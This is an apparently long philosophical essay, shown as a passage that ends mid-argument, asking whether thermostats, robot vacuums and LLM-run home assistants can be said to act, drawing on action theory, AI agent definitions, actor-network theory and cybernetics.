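# Object Agency: Whether Smart Devices That Learn Can Be Said to Act

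## Smart devices and the vocabulary of action

Object agency is the agency that people ascribe to things, and agency in general is the capacity to act. Household devices attract a good deal of this talk. "The vacuum decided to skip the bedroom because it knew the door was shut" is an ordinary thing to say about a robot vacuum. Whoever says it, and means it as it stands, makes four claims:

1. The vacuum had an effect. The bedroom floor stayed dirty because of something the machine did or left undone.
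2. It had a goal, cleaning the flat. Without one there would be nothing to skip: a parked car does not skip the bedroom.
3. It had a belief, that the door was shut, and the belief was true, since "knew" promises more than "believed".
4. It made a decision. Some other course was open, and the vacuum settled on this one.

Owners do run into this situation. In *Room inaccessible*, a 2020 thread on the forum of the vacuum maker Roborock, Tore described a robot that cleaned the living room at night while the bedroom door was closed. During the day the door was open and the robot was scheduled to clean the bedroom, but it reported the room as inaccessible. A Roborock employee explained that if a door was closed at the last cleaning, the robot treats it as closed at the next one. This does no harm on a full clean, because the robot reaches the doorway, detects the opening and goes in. But when the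 user sends it to that room alone, it leaves its dock, travels a short distance, stops, and plays a message that it cannot reach the target. In August 2020 Tore reported that a software update had fixed the problem.

Some parts of the ordinary sentence fit this case better than others. The effect is clear, and there is a goal at least in the sense that Roborock built the machine to clean. "Knew" is wrong, because the door was open and nobody can know something false. "Believed" is closer, if a memory entry that is one cleaning out of date can be a belief. Whether "decided" fits depends on what deciding is, since the rule allowed only one outcome once that entry was in place.

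### Four test devices

A fixed thermostat measures the air temperature and compares it with a set point, the temperature someone has chosen, such as 20 °C. It switches the heating on when the air is colder than the set point and off when it is warmer. It keeps no record of what happened, so it behaves the same way after a year of use.

A learning thermostat also rewrites its own schedule. According to Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)*, the device may use the user's temperature changes, its motion sensor and the location of the user's phone to update a preset temperature, shift the time of a scheduled event or add a new event. A reset erases the preferences it has learned. Users can also have it propose changes and wait for approval, in which case a notification arrives, in Google's wording, "when it wants to adjust your schedule". Some Nest models that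 never learn a schedule still learn what Google Nest's *An introduction to learning* calls Time-To-Temperature, which, as the name suggests, is how long the house takes to warm up or cool down.

A mapping vacuum uses its sensors to detect walls and build a floor plan, then navigates by it. iRobot describes a mapping run in which its Roomba does not clean. The robot avoids stairs, enters any open space, needs enough light to find its way, and saves the map at its dock. iRobot's *Guide to Imprint™ Smart Maps* explains that the user then divides the map into rooms and zones and can send the robot to one area or bar it from another. The user also supplies room names such as "bedroom."

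The last device is a home assistant run by a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text. It turns requests in ordinary speech into commands for other machines. The model cannot do this alone because, as Amazon points out, language models do not inherently support APIs, the interfaces through which one program calls on another. Amazon therefore built a separate layer to supply them for its assistant, Alexa+. That layer includes "experts", Amazon's term for bundles of systems, interfaces and instructions for one type of task, which let the assistant operate a Roborock vacuum. Google's counterpart, Gemini for Home, can start a household routine when a camera detects an event the user has described in plain words, according to Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations*. The makers of these products use the vocabulary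 of action freely. In *Empowering Service Providers and Hardware Partners with Gemini for Home*, Akella (2026), a product director at Google, describes a home that "acts proactively on your behalf".

The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt offers a way of putting such devices in order. Hildebrandt (2020), in *Smart technologies*, distinguishes three levels of smartness by how far a system can respond to its environment without human intervention:

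- *Logic-based systems* follow rules that someone laid down in advance. Her example is the simple thermostat. It has a minimal type of agency, in her view, because it couples perception with action, whereas a water tap gives water only after someone opens it. She would not call it smart, since it does not adapt to the way people set it.
- *Machine-learning systems* improve their performance of a given task by finding patterns in data about their surroundings. A learning thermostat belongs here.
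- *Multi-agent systems* consist of many agents, each with its own goals or scripts, whose interaction produces behaviour in the whole that nobody wrote into any part. A smart fridge may be one agent in a home, Hildebrandt writes, but a smart home made of cooperating agents is an environment.

The mapping vacuum fits partly into each of the lower two levels. It gets better at crossing the flat by building a map from its own readings, which is a sort of improvement through perception, but its rule about shut doors looks hand-written by an engineer. Hildebrandt listed Alexa among the machine-learning systems, but its successor is closer to the multi-agent level. It routes each request to whichever specialised model suits it, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and runs on a service that can deploy and coordinate several agents. This makes it harder to identify what acted in a sentence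 such as "the assistant turned off the lights".

### Action, intention and awareness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* separates three cases with examples like a fire burning a log, ants building a nest, and a person knitting a sweater. The fire is active and the log passive, but the ants act in a sense in which the fire does not, and a long tradition going back to Plato and Aristotle sets apart what human beings do intentionally. Ludwig Wittgenstein posed the best-known version of the question when he asked what is left over if one subtracts the fact that my arm goes up from the fact that I raise my arm. If a sleeper's arm goes up because someone tickles her, that is a mere happening, but raising it to hail a taxi is an action, even though her arm may move in the same way.

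The same subtraction applies to devices. When a thermostat's switch closes and the boiler lights, nobody disputes that this is an event with a cause and effects, like the burning of the log. People who say that the thermostat *turned on* the heating may mean only that, or they may mean that the thermostat belongs with the ants rather than the log.

*Intentionality* and *intention* sound alike but mean different things. Intentionality is aboutness, which both a belief about the weather and a fear of dogs have. An intention is being set on doing something, and to act intentionally is to act on purpose. Someone can believe that it is raining without intending anything. Similarly, a vacuum's map could be about the flat without the vacuum intending to clean it, so an argument that the map is about the flat does not establish that the vacuum has an intention.

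*Awareness* means subjective experience, such as feeling warm or cold, and is different from sensing. A thermostat senses temperature, in that its state varies with the temperature of the room. Nobody has shown that it feels the warmth, or that any of the other three devices feels anything. How closely awareness is tied to action is open to argument. Hornsby (1998), in *Agents’ experience and knowledge*, raises the possibility that all conscious creatures that do things have a certain experience of agency, whether or not they are rational agents who do things intentionally. If so, a creature could be aware in what it does without ever acting on purpose. This leaves open whether something could act with no awareness at all, which is the question that matters for devices.

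### The standard account of action

Most philosophers of action start from, or argue against, a position developed from the work of Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* divides this position into a conception of what an action is and a theory of what makes an action intentional.

According to this conception, an event is an action if it is intentional under some description. Suppose that you come home, turn on the light and thereby alert a burglar you knew nothing about. You did not mean to alert him, but doing so was still your action, because the same event was intentional when described as turning on the light. Unintentional actions therefore depend on intentional ones. If a vacuum never does anything intentionally, it does nothing unintentionally either, so it cannot knock over a vase by accident as a clumsy guest might. It would cause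 the vase to fall much as a draught could.

The theory adds a causal condition, so that something is an intentional action if the agent's mental states cause it in the right way and make sense of it from the agent's own point of view. In Davidson's early version, these states are a desire and a belief. For example, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He may also want a bottle of cream soda and believe that Gus sells it. Both pairs would make sense of the trip, but Davidson held that the haircut is Larry's actual reason because that desire and belief caused him to go. Later philosophers, including Michael Bratman, argued that intentions are distinct states that do not reduce to beliefs and desires, and many versions of the theory now give intention the central place.

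The words "in the right way" are meant to exclude cases like Davidson's climber, who wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire cause the movement, but he does not let go on purpose. Philosophers have proposed many repairs, often requiring that the mental states keep guiding the movement as it happens, but none has won general agreement.

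The sentence about the vacuum has the same form as the explanation of Larry's trip. It cites a belief (the door is shut), assumes a goal (cleaning what can be reached) and gives the two as the reason for what happened. Devices have little trouble meeting the causal part of the theory. If a flat battery had stopped the robot, the door entry in its memory would have explained nothing, like Larry's taste for cream soda. An engineer could find out whether the battery or the entry stopped it. A case like the climber's would arise if an entry reading "door closed" happened to crash the navigation software. The entry would keep the robot out of the bedroom, but no one would then call the shut door the robot's reason.

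The difficulty is whether devices have the mental states that the standard theory requires. Most defenders of the theory hold that a system has beliefs and desires only if it has the right internal states with the right contents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is far from obvious whether artificial systems do. Davidson held that only a being with linguistic competence can have such attitudes. Both thermostats and the vacuum fail that test, but the home assistant is a hard case because it produces fluent language. Daniel Dennett held instead that ascribing beliefs is appropriate whenever it yields successful predictions. On that view, there is no obvious obstacle to crediting machines with beliefs and intentional agency.

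### Agents in computer science

Computer scientists use "agent" far more freely. Russell and Norvig (2010), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their widely used textbook on artificial intelligence, define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting upon it through actuators, the parts that produce its outputs. A percept is what the agent takes in at one moment. Its behaviour is then a function

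*f* : *P*\* → *A*

where *P*\* is the set of all possible sequences of percepts and *A* the set of available actions. For every history of inputs, the function gives an output. Engineers often call such a rule for getting from what a system senses to what it does a policy.

Russell and Norvig's first illustration is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. At each step it perceives which square it is on and whether there is dirt there, and it can move left, move right, suck or do nothing. One simple policy is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. With four possible percepts, a table listing the action for every history of up to three steps has 84 rows, while a program that produces the same behaviour needs only a couple of rules. Russell and Norvig therefore distinguish the function, which maps percept histories to actions, from the program. The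 function describes behaviour from outside, and many different mechanisms could produce it. Their definition of an agent does not require any of these mechanisms to contain a belief.

All four test devices qualify as agents on these terms, and Russell, Norvig and Roli list thermostats alongside humans and robots in *Intelligent agents*, a set of slides based on the textbook. Franklin and Graesser (1996) objected in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* that if receiving input is sensing and producing output is acting, then every program is an agent. They proposed a narrower definition, on which an agent must also pursue its own agenda over time and affect what it will sense later. This excludes a payroll program, which runs once and whose output does not normally change its next input, but they admit that it still includes the thermostat.

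Russell and Norvig treat the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, and do not claim that it marks a division in nature. They write that one could treat a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" when it perceives "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help anyone to understand the calculator. A manufacturer who calls a product an agent in this sense is therefore making a true but rather modest claim, without saying that the product acts as people do.

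The two accounts sort the devices as follows.

| Device | Level, after Hildebrandt | Agent for Russell and Norvig? | Agent on the standard account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed thermostat | Logic-based | Yes | Very doubtful: a switch and a set point explain all that it does |
| Learning thermostat | Machine learning | Yes | Doubtful: it stores the user's preferences, which need not amount to desires of its own |
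| Mapping vacuum | Between logic-based and machine learning | Yes | Open to dispute: it turns on whether an entry in a map can be a belief |
| Home assistant | Machine learning, moving towards multi-agent | Yes, though it is unclear where the agent ends | The most disputed: it has the language that Davidson required, or a good imitation of it |

The entries in the last column assume realism about mental states. For someone who follows Dennett, they would depend on how well talk of beliefs and desires predicts each device's behavior. Neither account alone answers the question about ordinary speech. The computer scientists' definition is too broad, since someone who says the vacuum decided to skip the bedroom means more than that it has sensors and a motor. A device that fails the standard account may still act in some lesser sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can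 read the standard theory as describing one central kind of agency, leaving room for more basic kinds that need no mental representations.

Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, suggests drawing up a profile for each system instead of searching for a single dividing line. He scores systems on eight properties, among them goal-directedness, learning, flexibility and the ability to reflect on one's own goals, and finds that a modern recommender system (software that picks the next video, say) scores well on some and very badly on others. A profile of this kind shows which ingredients of action the thermostats, the vacuum and the assistant have, but not whether those ingredients are enough to say that they act.

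## Agency as having effects

Someone who says that the vacuum decided to skip the bedroom is claiming at least that the machine had an effect. Having an effect is enough for agency in actor-network theory, a school of sociology that traces how people and things together bring about an outcome. The theory defines an actor as anything that makes a difference to what happens, whether or not it wants, learns or feels anything.

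### Latour's seat belt

The sociologist Bruno Latour (1992), in *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, tells of a driver in a bad mood who tries to set off without his seat belt. A red light flashes, then an alarm sounds, so shrill that he usually buckles up after ten seconds. This time he holds out for twenty. An engineer then wires the ignition to a sensor in the belt so that the car will not start until the belt is fastened. The driver has his mechanics disconnect the sensor, and the engineers respond with a belt that straps him in whenever he closes the door. "I cannot be bad anymore," he concludes, crediting the result to himself, the car, the engineers and the police together.

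Latour complains that sociologists look for what holds society together in people's norms and habits, find too little there, and overlook how much objects contribute. A driver might wear a seat belt out of habit or because a circuit makes him, and a police officer at the roadside would see no difference. Latour calls objects that contribute in this way nonhuman actants. The term "actant" comes from the study of stories, where it means anything that plays a part in the plot, such as a prince or a magic sword.

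He also suggests finding out what a thing does by imagining what people, or other things, would have to do if it were not there. Without hinges, anyone who wanted to enter a building would have to knock a hole in the wall and brick it up again. By the same method, a fixed thermostat does the work of someone who sits beside the boiler all night with a thermometer. Latour calls this transfer of work delegation. Things also require certain behavior from their users, which he calls prescription. A door with a strong spring requires visitors to be quick, and one with a hydraulic closer requires a firm push, which kept out his small nephews and his grandmother. Tore's robot vacuum likewise required the bedroom door to be open during one cleaning if he wanted to send the robot to that room alone at the next.

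This notion of agency is very broad, but a claim that something has a particular effect can still be false. A falling stone drives the sixteenth-century roasting spit in the old hospital at Beaune, and the little mechanical man who seems to turn it by a handle contributes nothing. A home assistant can mislead in the same way. The voice that announces that the lights are off may have played little or no part in turning them off.

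Latour claims more than that things have effects. He sees only actors, some human and some not, who exchange their properties, and he holds that calling a machine a "mere automatism" projects as much onto it as calling it a loving creature. The seat-belt story does not support this stronger view. It shows that the belt changes what the driver does. But the driver also wishes to break the law, resents the alarm and can explain why he had the sensor disconnected, and the story describes nothing comparable in the belt.

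### Furniture, pets and learning devices

Consumer researchers took up the idea under the name "object agency". In *The Flickering Consumer*, Borgerson (2014) argued that her field had paid too much attention to a single, autonomous human subject and too little to the relations between consumers and things. According to *When your dog matches your decor* (Syrjälä and Norrgrann, 2019), she also divided agency into causing effects, which both subjects and objects do, and showing intentions, which only subjects do because only they can plan and initiate.

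Syrjälä and Norrgrann applied this division to Finnish homes. They drew on interviews with pet owners, their own diaries and a blog about building a house, and two large Facebook groups, one for dog owners and one for interior decoration. On their account, furniture has only effects. A sofa in a shop catches a buyer's eye, and a comfortable bed leaves its owner rested. Pets also have intentions. One owner bought a dog bed to match the room, but the new Labrador puppy never slept in it. Another owner's cats would drink only from a designer vase or, occasionally, a running tap. Another household stacked thirty kilos of dog food in the sauna because dogs tend to knock over the pretty containers that decorators recommend.

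These anecdotes illustrate the division but don't test it. The paper started from that division, with furniture on one side and pets on the other, and the owners spoke of their animals' wishes and refusals from the outset.

The study does not discuss smart devices, but its scheme separates living from non-living things and attributes purposes only to the living. A learning thermostat would therefore be classed with the sofa, however much it learned. Yet the examples meant to show intention in pets all concern behaviour, such as a puppy leaving its bed unused or a cat settling in a spot nobody assigned to it. A robot vacuum that turns back from the bedroom its owner sent it to also departs from its owner's plan. If such behaviour is evidence of intention in pets, it is also evidence of intention in the vacuum. Excluding the vacuum because it is not alive would make life the criterion rather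 than behaviour, and that criterion would need a justification.

Borgerson's words "plan" and "initiate" do not settle the matter either. A mapping vacuum computes a route before following it, and a scheduled run begins with nobody at home. Whether this is planning, or only what engineers call planning, depends on what an intention is. Consumer researchers do not always limit intention to living things. Syrjälä and other colleagues had earlier compared a live horse with horsemeat and concluded that some capacity for intention may emerge in both, which would make it hard to rule out a thermostat.

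### Smart objects and their "experience"

Other consumer researchers treat smart objects as a distinct class. In *Consumer and Object Experience in the Internet of Things*, Hoffman and Novak (2018) describe a consumer and her devices as an assemblage, a whole whose properties arise from the interaction of its parts. In *Relationship journeys in the internet of things*, from the same year, they argue that smart objects have degrees of agency, autonomy and authority, which give them their own capacities for interaction.

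In their ordinary senses, autonomy and authority distinguish a learning thermostat from a sofa. The thermostat has autonomy because it works out a change to the schedule without anyone prompting it, and it has authority if the change then takes effect. A user who makes the thermostat wait for approval removes its authority but not its autonomy. But this comparison relies only on autonomy and authority, so it doesn't explain agency, the third term.

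*Relationship journeys in the internet of things* also uses "agency" in a second sense. Agency and communion are the two dimensions of its model of relationships, which it borrows from the psychology of how people deal with one another, where agency means roughly assertiveness and communion means warmth. The model yields master–servant, partner and unstable relationships between consumers and their devices. A vacuum would presumably score higher on agency in a household that arranged its day around the cleaning than in one that started the machine by hand, even though its abilities would be the same in both.

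Hoffman and Novak also hold that smart objects have their own kinds of experience. They define a consumer's experience by the properties, capacities and roles that emerge when consumer and object interact, whereas marketing scholars traditionally understood it as her inner, subjective response to a product. An experience is enabling if it extends or expands the consumer's self, and constraining if it restricts or reduces that self. They define an object's experience in a parallel way. On this reading, a vacuum that maps a hallway, meets a shut door and returns to its dock has had an experience, even if it felt nothing.

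They argue that consumers gain access to this experience through "object-oriented anthropomorphism", which means evaluating the part an object plays without taking the human point of view as the standard. Calling this "access" assumes that the experience exists. Psychologists have tested when people treat objects as having minds, but those experiments are evidence about the people, and the results could be the same even if no object had any experience.

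Later work on consumer ethics applies the assemblage idea to a smartwatch and a robot vacuum. Both cases are composites drawn from long familiarity with such products, so they illustrate the approach but don't test it. The watch tracks its wearer's movement and pulse, prompts her to stand up and suggests workouts. She can ignore the reminders, silence them or change her targets. A view of how much she ought to move emerges from this interaction, and it may differ from both her earlier view and the one the manufacturer built in. A software update can later shift it again. In the other case, a family with two children and a dog has a rule that whoever makes a mess on the floor cleans it up. Within a week of the family buying the vacuum, an adult is telling it to clean up through a voice assistant, and the rule has lapsed.

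This work sorts interactions into three levels:

- *Basic* interactions are momentary and work like reflexes. The vacuum stops short of a vase.
- *Aware* interactions involve telling one sort of episode from another and giving a learned response. The vacuum maps a way round a new obstacle, and the watch fits its reminders to the wearer's habits.
- *Conscious* interactions combine many episodes, reflect on them and may draw on outside knowledge. If the dog is afraid of the vacuum but the family would rather run it while they are out, the adults have to weigh one against the other.

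On this account, smartwatches and robot vacuums reach the first two levels, and the vacuum falls short of the third. The label "aware" is misleading here because a device qualifies by distinguishing between situations and responding as it has learned to, which it could do without any subjective experience. "Conscious" is misleading in the same way, because it is defined by what a system does with past episodes. A home assistant that reviewed a month of requests and revised its routines might meet that definition, but whether it felt anything would remain an open question.

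The levels distinguish a learning thermostat from a fixed one, which stays at the basic level. They can do this because they depend on how a device arrives at its response, which the plain notion of agency as having effects does not take into account.

### The sofa problem

Suppose one thermostat has learned from a week of corrections to let the house cool to 17 °C at eleven at night, and an installer has programmed the same schedule into another. As long as the household keeps its habits, the two devices have the same effects on the rooms, the boiler and the heating bill. If agency is only a matter of having effects, both thermostats are agents to the same degree, even though only one has learned.

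Someone who defines agency as having effects can point out that a thermostat that learns and one that doesn't would have different effects if the family started going to bed later, because only the first would adjust. But a sofa also changes with use. Its cushions take the shape of whoever sits there most, which affects how it feels to the next visitor. Distinguishing the thermostat's learning from the sofa's wear requires a further idea, such as a goal that the change serves.

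The size of a device's effects does not help determine whether it acts. A thermostat that fails during a frost and lets the pipes burst affects the house far more than one that works, but it is no more an agent.

Actor-network theory's distinction between intermediaries and mediators looks more promising, but it does not separate devices that learn from other objects. An intermediary passes on what it receives, so anyone who knows the input can predict the output, whereas a mediator changes what passes through it. A home assistant run by a language model is a good example of a mediator, since nobody can predict its reply from the request. But a billiard ball can also count as a mediator, and so could a sticking valve. Many objects that do not learn are unpredictable, and much of what a learning thermostat learns makes its behaviour more regular.

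The relational reply is that agency belongs to collectives of people and things rather than to single items, so there is no need to draw a line between sofa and vacuum. Syrjälä and Norrgrann, following actor-network theory, attribute purposeful action to such collectives and describe agency as moving back and forth among the members. "The vacuum skipped the bedroom" would then be shorthand for what a robot, a door, a rule about remembered doors and an owner's command for one room did together. This view has considerable merit, since in Tore's case a change to any one of the four could have got the bedroom cleaned, and Roborock's update changed the rule.

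Still, a home with a learning thermostat behaves differently from one without, and it is reasonable to ask which part accounts for the difference. The natural way to find out is to swap one part and leave the rest alone, which means considering the parts individually again. The relational view also fits badly with the division of agency into effects and intentions. If purposes belong to the whole household, there is no more reason to attribute them to the cat than to the vase it drinks from. Yet Syrjälä and Norrgrann reserve purposeful agency for living things while also attributing it to the collective, and it is hard to see how both can be right.

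### Agency as a status

Timaite and Castelle (2025) agree in *Agents without Agency* that agency is relational but object to treating it as an effect. They argue that actor-network theory largely takes the categories of human and nonhuman for granted and fails to address power and accountability. They cite the sociologist Monica Casper, who warned in 1994 that attributing agency to nonhumans may deflect attention from the people who should be held accountable.

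Their own view is that agency is a status that people settle in their dealings with one another, and that it can vary with the observer and the setting. To define this status more exactly, they borrow two dimensions, flexibility and accountability, from the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman. Flexibility covers controlling one's behaviour, composing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means that others praise or blame an agent for what it did, and treat it as entitled or obliged to act in certain ways.

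Timaite and Castelle then check six definitions of an agent from 1990s AI research against this list, including Russell and Norvig's and Franklin and Graesser's. All six include control and composition. Only one, by the multi-agent researcher Cristiano Castelfranchi, includes anticipation, and it is also the only one with any element of accountability, namely obligation. Because Timaite and Castelle picked exemplary definitions instead of drawing a sample, the result is weak evidence of how common the omission was, though some of the definitions come from the field's best-known texts.

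On this account, a sofa is not an agent, because nobody asks it to explain itself. The account nearly excludes the vacuum too, because although Tore's robot played a message, its manufacturer, Roborock, answered for the uncleaned bedroom.

Timaite and Castelle suggest asking users of AI agents whether they would blame one for a failure, consider it answerable, or give it a gift and expect something in return. Blame seems pointless to them partly because, they say, present-day models do not keep learning from what happens. A learning thermostat does change after its user overrules it, so correcting it has a point. But correction is less than blame, because the thermostat receives a new temperature setting to learn from and nobody expects it to justify the old one.

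Timaite and Castelle also have a political worry. A firm that persuades the public that its product is an agent can blame the product when something goes wrong. They call this "agency washing" and think that granting AI agents legal personhood would allow it. Google's advertising of a home that acts proactively on its owner's behalf shows how such wording could shift blame. If the home unlocked the front door to a stranger, "the assistant did it" would be true in the weak sense that the assistant had an effect, but it would leave out the company that designed the assistant. How the law should divide responsibility is a separate question, but Timaite and Castelle note that authorities can grant a status and take it back, as California has done with self-driving cars.

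If agency is a status that people confer, however, it is unclear how anyone could confer it by mistake. Timaite and Castelle come close to accepting this. They write that, by their standards, language models are indeed agents for the researchers who study them as deceivers and schemers, and only for those researchers. Yet the charge of agency washing seems to require that attributions of agency can be wrong, because a firm that shifts blame onto its product is presumably misdescribing who did what. Timaite and Castelle could reply that the charge concerns who ought to answer for the harm and does not depend on any hidden fact about the machine. That would be enough to keep Roborock answerable for its robots, but it would not settle whether the vacuum was pursuing anything when it turned back from the bedroom door.

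## Built-in goals and whose goals they are

In the plainest sense, a device pursues something if it keeps adjusting what it does until a certain state comes about. A fixed thermostat is the simplest of the test devices that do this. If its set point is 20 °C, it switches the heating on when the air is below 19.5 °C and off when the air is above 20.5 °C, and leaves the switch alone between those limits.

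On a winter morning the room is at 18 °C, so the heating comes on. It stays on until the room is just above 20.5 °C. The radiators are still hot, so the air may reach 20.8 °C before it starts to cool. The heating then stays off until the room falls below 19.5 °C, when the cycle begins again. At 20 °C the heating may therefore be on or off, depending on which limit the room crossed last. The gap between the limits protects the boiler, because if the device switched at 20 °C in both directions, every draught would start or stop the burner.

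Engineers call this negative feedback. The device's output changes what it senses, and the gap between the sensed value and the set point, called the error, determines the next output. A timer that runs the boiler for twenty minutes in every hour has no feedback. It may keep the room just as warm on an ordinary day, but if someone leaves a window open, only the thermostat runs the boiler for longer. The idea is old. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes a 1624 description of a furnace by the inventor Cornelis Drebbel that would keep a fire at any desired heat.

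### Ranked drives in a robot vacuum

A robot vacuum has several built-in goals, and they can conflict. A simple model might have three, ranked in this order: stay away from stairs, return to the dock when the battery falls below 15%, and cover the floor. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who later co-founded iRobot, described a way to settle such conflicts in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986). Robots of the time usually modelled their surroundings, made a plan and then carried it out, so one slow stage held up the whole machine. Brooks instead divided the work by task into layers, each running from sensors to motors. The lowest avoided obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. All the layers ran at once, and where two signals met, one layer could block the other's signal or replace it for a short time.

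In the vacuum, a signal from the sensor that detects a drop would override any other command to the wheels, and the docking layer's commands would override those of the layer that covers the floor.

| Situation | Cover the floor | Return to the dock | Avoid stairs | What the wheels do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery at 60%, clear floor ahead | Forward | No signal | No signal | Forward |
| Battery at 12%, dock to the left | Forward | Turn left | No signal | Turn left |
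| Battery at 12%, stairs between robot and dock | Forward | Forward | Reverse | Reverse |

Once the robot has backed away from the edge, the stair signal stops and the docking layer steers again. The robot does not weigh one drive against another, so a low battery overrides cleaning however dirty the bedroom is. A person with a cordless vacuum might well finish the last corner before recharging. An owner who says that the robot left the bedroom because it wanted to recharge has correctly identified the signal that steered it. But an engineer chose the order of the drives, and the robot cannot change it.

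### Purpose as behaviour steered by error

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) gives the classic argument that some machines have purposes. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which had to forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

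"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposes studying any object, living or not, through its inputs and outputs alone. It calls behaviour *active* if the object supplies the energy for it, and *purposeful* if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event.

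Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow deny that every machine is purposeful in the sense of being directed at a goal. A roulette wheel is deliberately designed to have no goal. A clock has a purpose for the people who made it, but its hands do not move towards any final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but someone can also fire it at random. Reaching a goal is part of how a target-seeking torpedo works. They therefore distinguish the maker's purpose from the purposefulness of the machine itself.

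"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" reserves the word *teleological* for purposeful behaviour controlled by the remaining error, the gap between the current state and the goal. A thermostat behaves this way, though strictly only together with its boiler, because the paper classes an object that merely controls energy from outside itself as passive. Teleology had a bad name because it seemed to require future states to cause present ones. The thermostat doesn't require this, because its switch closes in response to an error that already exists.

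Rosenblueth and colleagues' most striking evidence that one analysis suits both people and machines comes from medicine. A machine that steers toward a moving light may overshoot, correct too strongly and swing further each time until it misses. When a patient with damage to the cerebellum is asked to lift a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues inferred that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement. The comparison is good evidence about how the movement goes wrong, but much weaker evidence about what it is to want the water. They remark that a person selects a purpose and the muscles then follow automatically, which doesn't explain the wanting.

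The philosopher Richard Taylor criticised the essay's definitions in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He pointed out that the essay counts any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour, so a still object behaves whenever the things around it move. He also noted that the essay never defines "correlation". The word ordinarily means only that two things stand in some mutual relation, and on that reading almost any state would qualify as a goal. He doubted that anyone could tell which goal an inanimate process has without implicitly bringing in human purposes.

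An experiment can partly answer the objection that any of a device's effects could be called its goal. A working thermostat affects the temperature of the room, the gas bill and the position of a switch. If someone opens a window and the room cools, the thermostat runs the heating for longer to warm it again and lets the gas bill rise, so the bill is not its goal.

The same test can also support Taylor. If someone puts a lamp beside the thermostat, the sensor stays at 20 °C while the rest of the room cools to 16 °C, and the device does nothing. If we judge its goal by what it corrects, the goal was to control the temperature of its own sensor. People wanted a warm room, so they say the device failed to keep it warm.

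Defining purpose as a relation to an actual object also makes it hard to account for goals that are missing. If someone has put the dock away in a cupboard, the vacuum still searches for it in a way that looks purposeful, although no signal from the dock can guide the search. An engineer could say that the goal is an internal reading, "docked", which does not require a dock to be there. But this means looking inside the machine for the goal instead of studying only its inputs and outputs.

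Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior* that Taylor objected to nearly everything in the essay. They imagined a car following a man along a road to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if a mechanism steered it instead of a driver. It may make no difference to an analysis of the car's path, but the police would question a driver, whereas if a mechanism were steering, they would look for whoever built and aimed it.

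### Beliefs and meanings in a thermostat

Taylor's own account of purpose, given later in the exchange, relied on belief and desire. He understood belief so broadly that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. In this broad sense, a machine might have beliefs too, as the computer scientist John McCarthy argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979).

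McCarthy attributed three possible beliefs to a simple thermostat, that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. It has no beliefs about the weather, its own beliefs, or even whether the heating is on. McCarthy held that such a description is legitimate if it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps people predict, repair or improve the machine. The description is useful when a lamp is warming the thermostat. Someone who hears "The thermostat thinks it's warm in here" knows to move the lamp, and understands that the room is cold because the thermostat is mistaken about the temperature, not because its switch is faulty.

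The philosopher John Searle rejected this in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He held that the study of the mind begins from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that implies otherwise is false. That is a fair report of where most people start, but it will not persuade someone who, like McCarthy, means by "belief" only what the description is useful for. Searle's later distinction between three ways of speaking, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), is more helpful:

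- *Original* intentionality belongs to a state that is about something without anyone's interpretation. Searle also called it intrinsic. A thirsty person's desire for water is about water whatever anyone else thinks.
- *Derived* intentionality belongs to things that mean something because people use them to mean it. A French sentence can mean that the speaker is thirsty, but only because French speakers use those words in that way.
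- *As-if* intentionality is not intentionality at all. Someone who says that a lawn is thirsty means that it is dry and behaves in some respects as though it wanted water.

The figure "20" on a thermostat's dial has derived intentionality, since people agreed what the numeral and the degree sign stand for. Searle would call "The thermostat wants the room warm" as-if talk. Calling a goal derived implies that it exists and came from somewhere else, whereas an as-if goal is only a manner of speaking.

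Neither label quite fits the way the thermostat works. Its steering does not depend on interpretation as the meaning of a sentence does, even though somebody built the device to steer. If all French speakers began to use the sentence about thirst to say they were hungry, its meaning would change. But if the household relabeled the dial in degrees Fahrenheit, the thermostat would go on holding the air at the same temperature. Searle could accept this and still deny that the steering is *about* anything, because he tied original intentionality to consciousness.

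### The argument from derivation

People who deny that devices have goals often appeal to where the goals came from. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Someone else, a designer or a user, put the device's goal there.
2. A goal that someone puts into a thing remains that person's goal and does not become the thing's.
3. So the device has no goal of its own.

Anyone who thinks that acting requires a goal of one's own will add that the device does not act.

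In *Machine Intentions*, Berkich (2018) discusses the sceptics' argument that because a design specification fixes a machine's purpose, the machine has at most an agency derived from its designer's, even when its behaviour surprises the designer. On this view, a Mars rover only extends what its engineers do. Berkich adds that any such argument needs some property that original agents must have and machines cannot, and he examines the candidate that the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker proposed in 1981.

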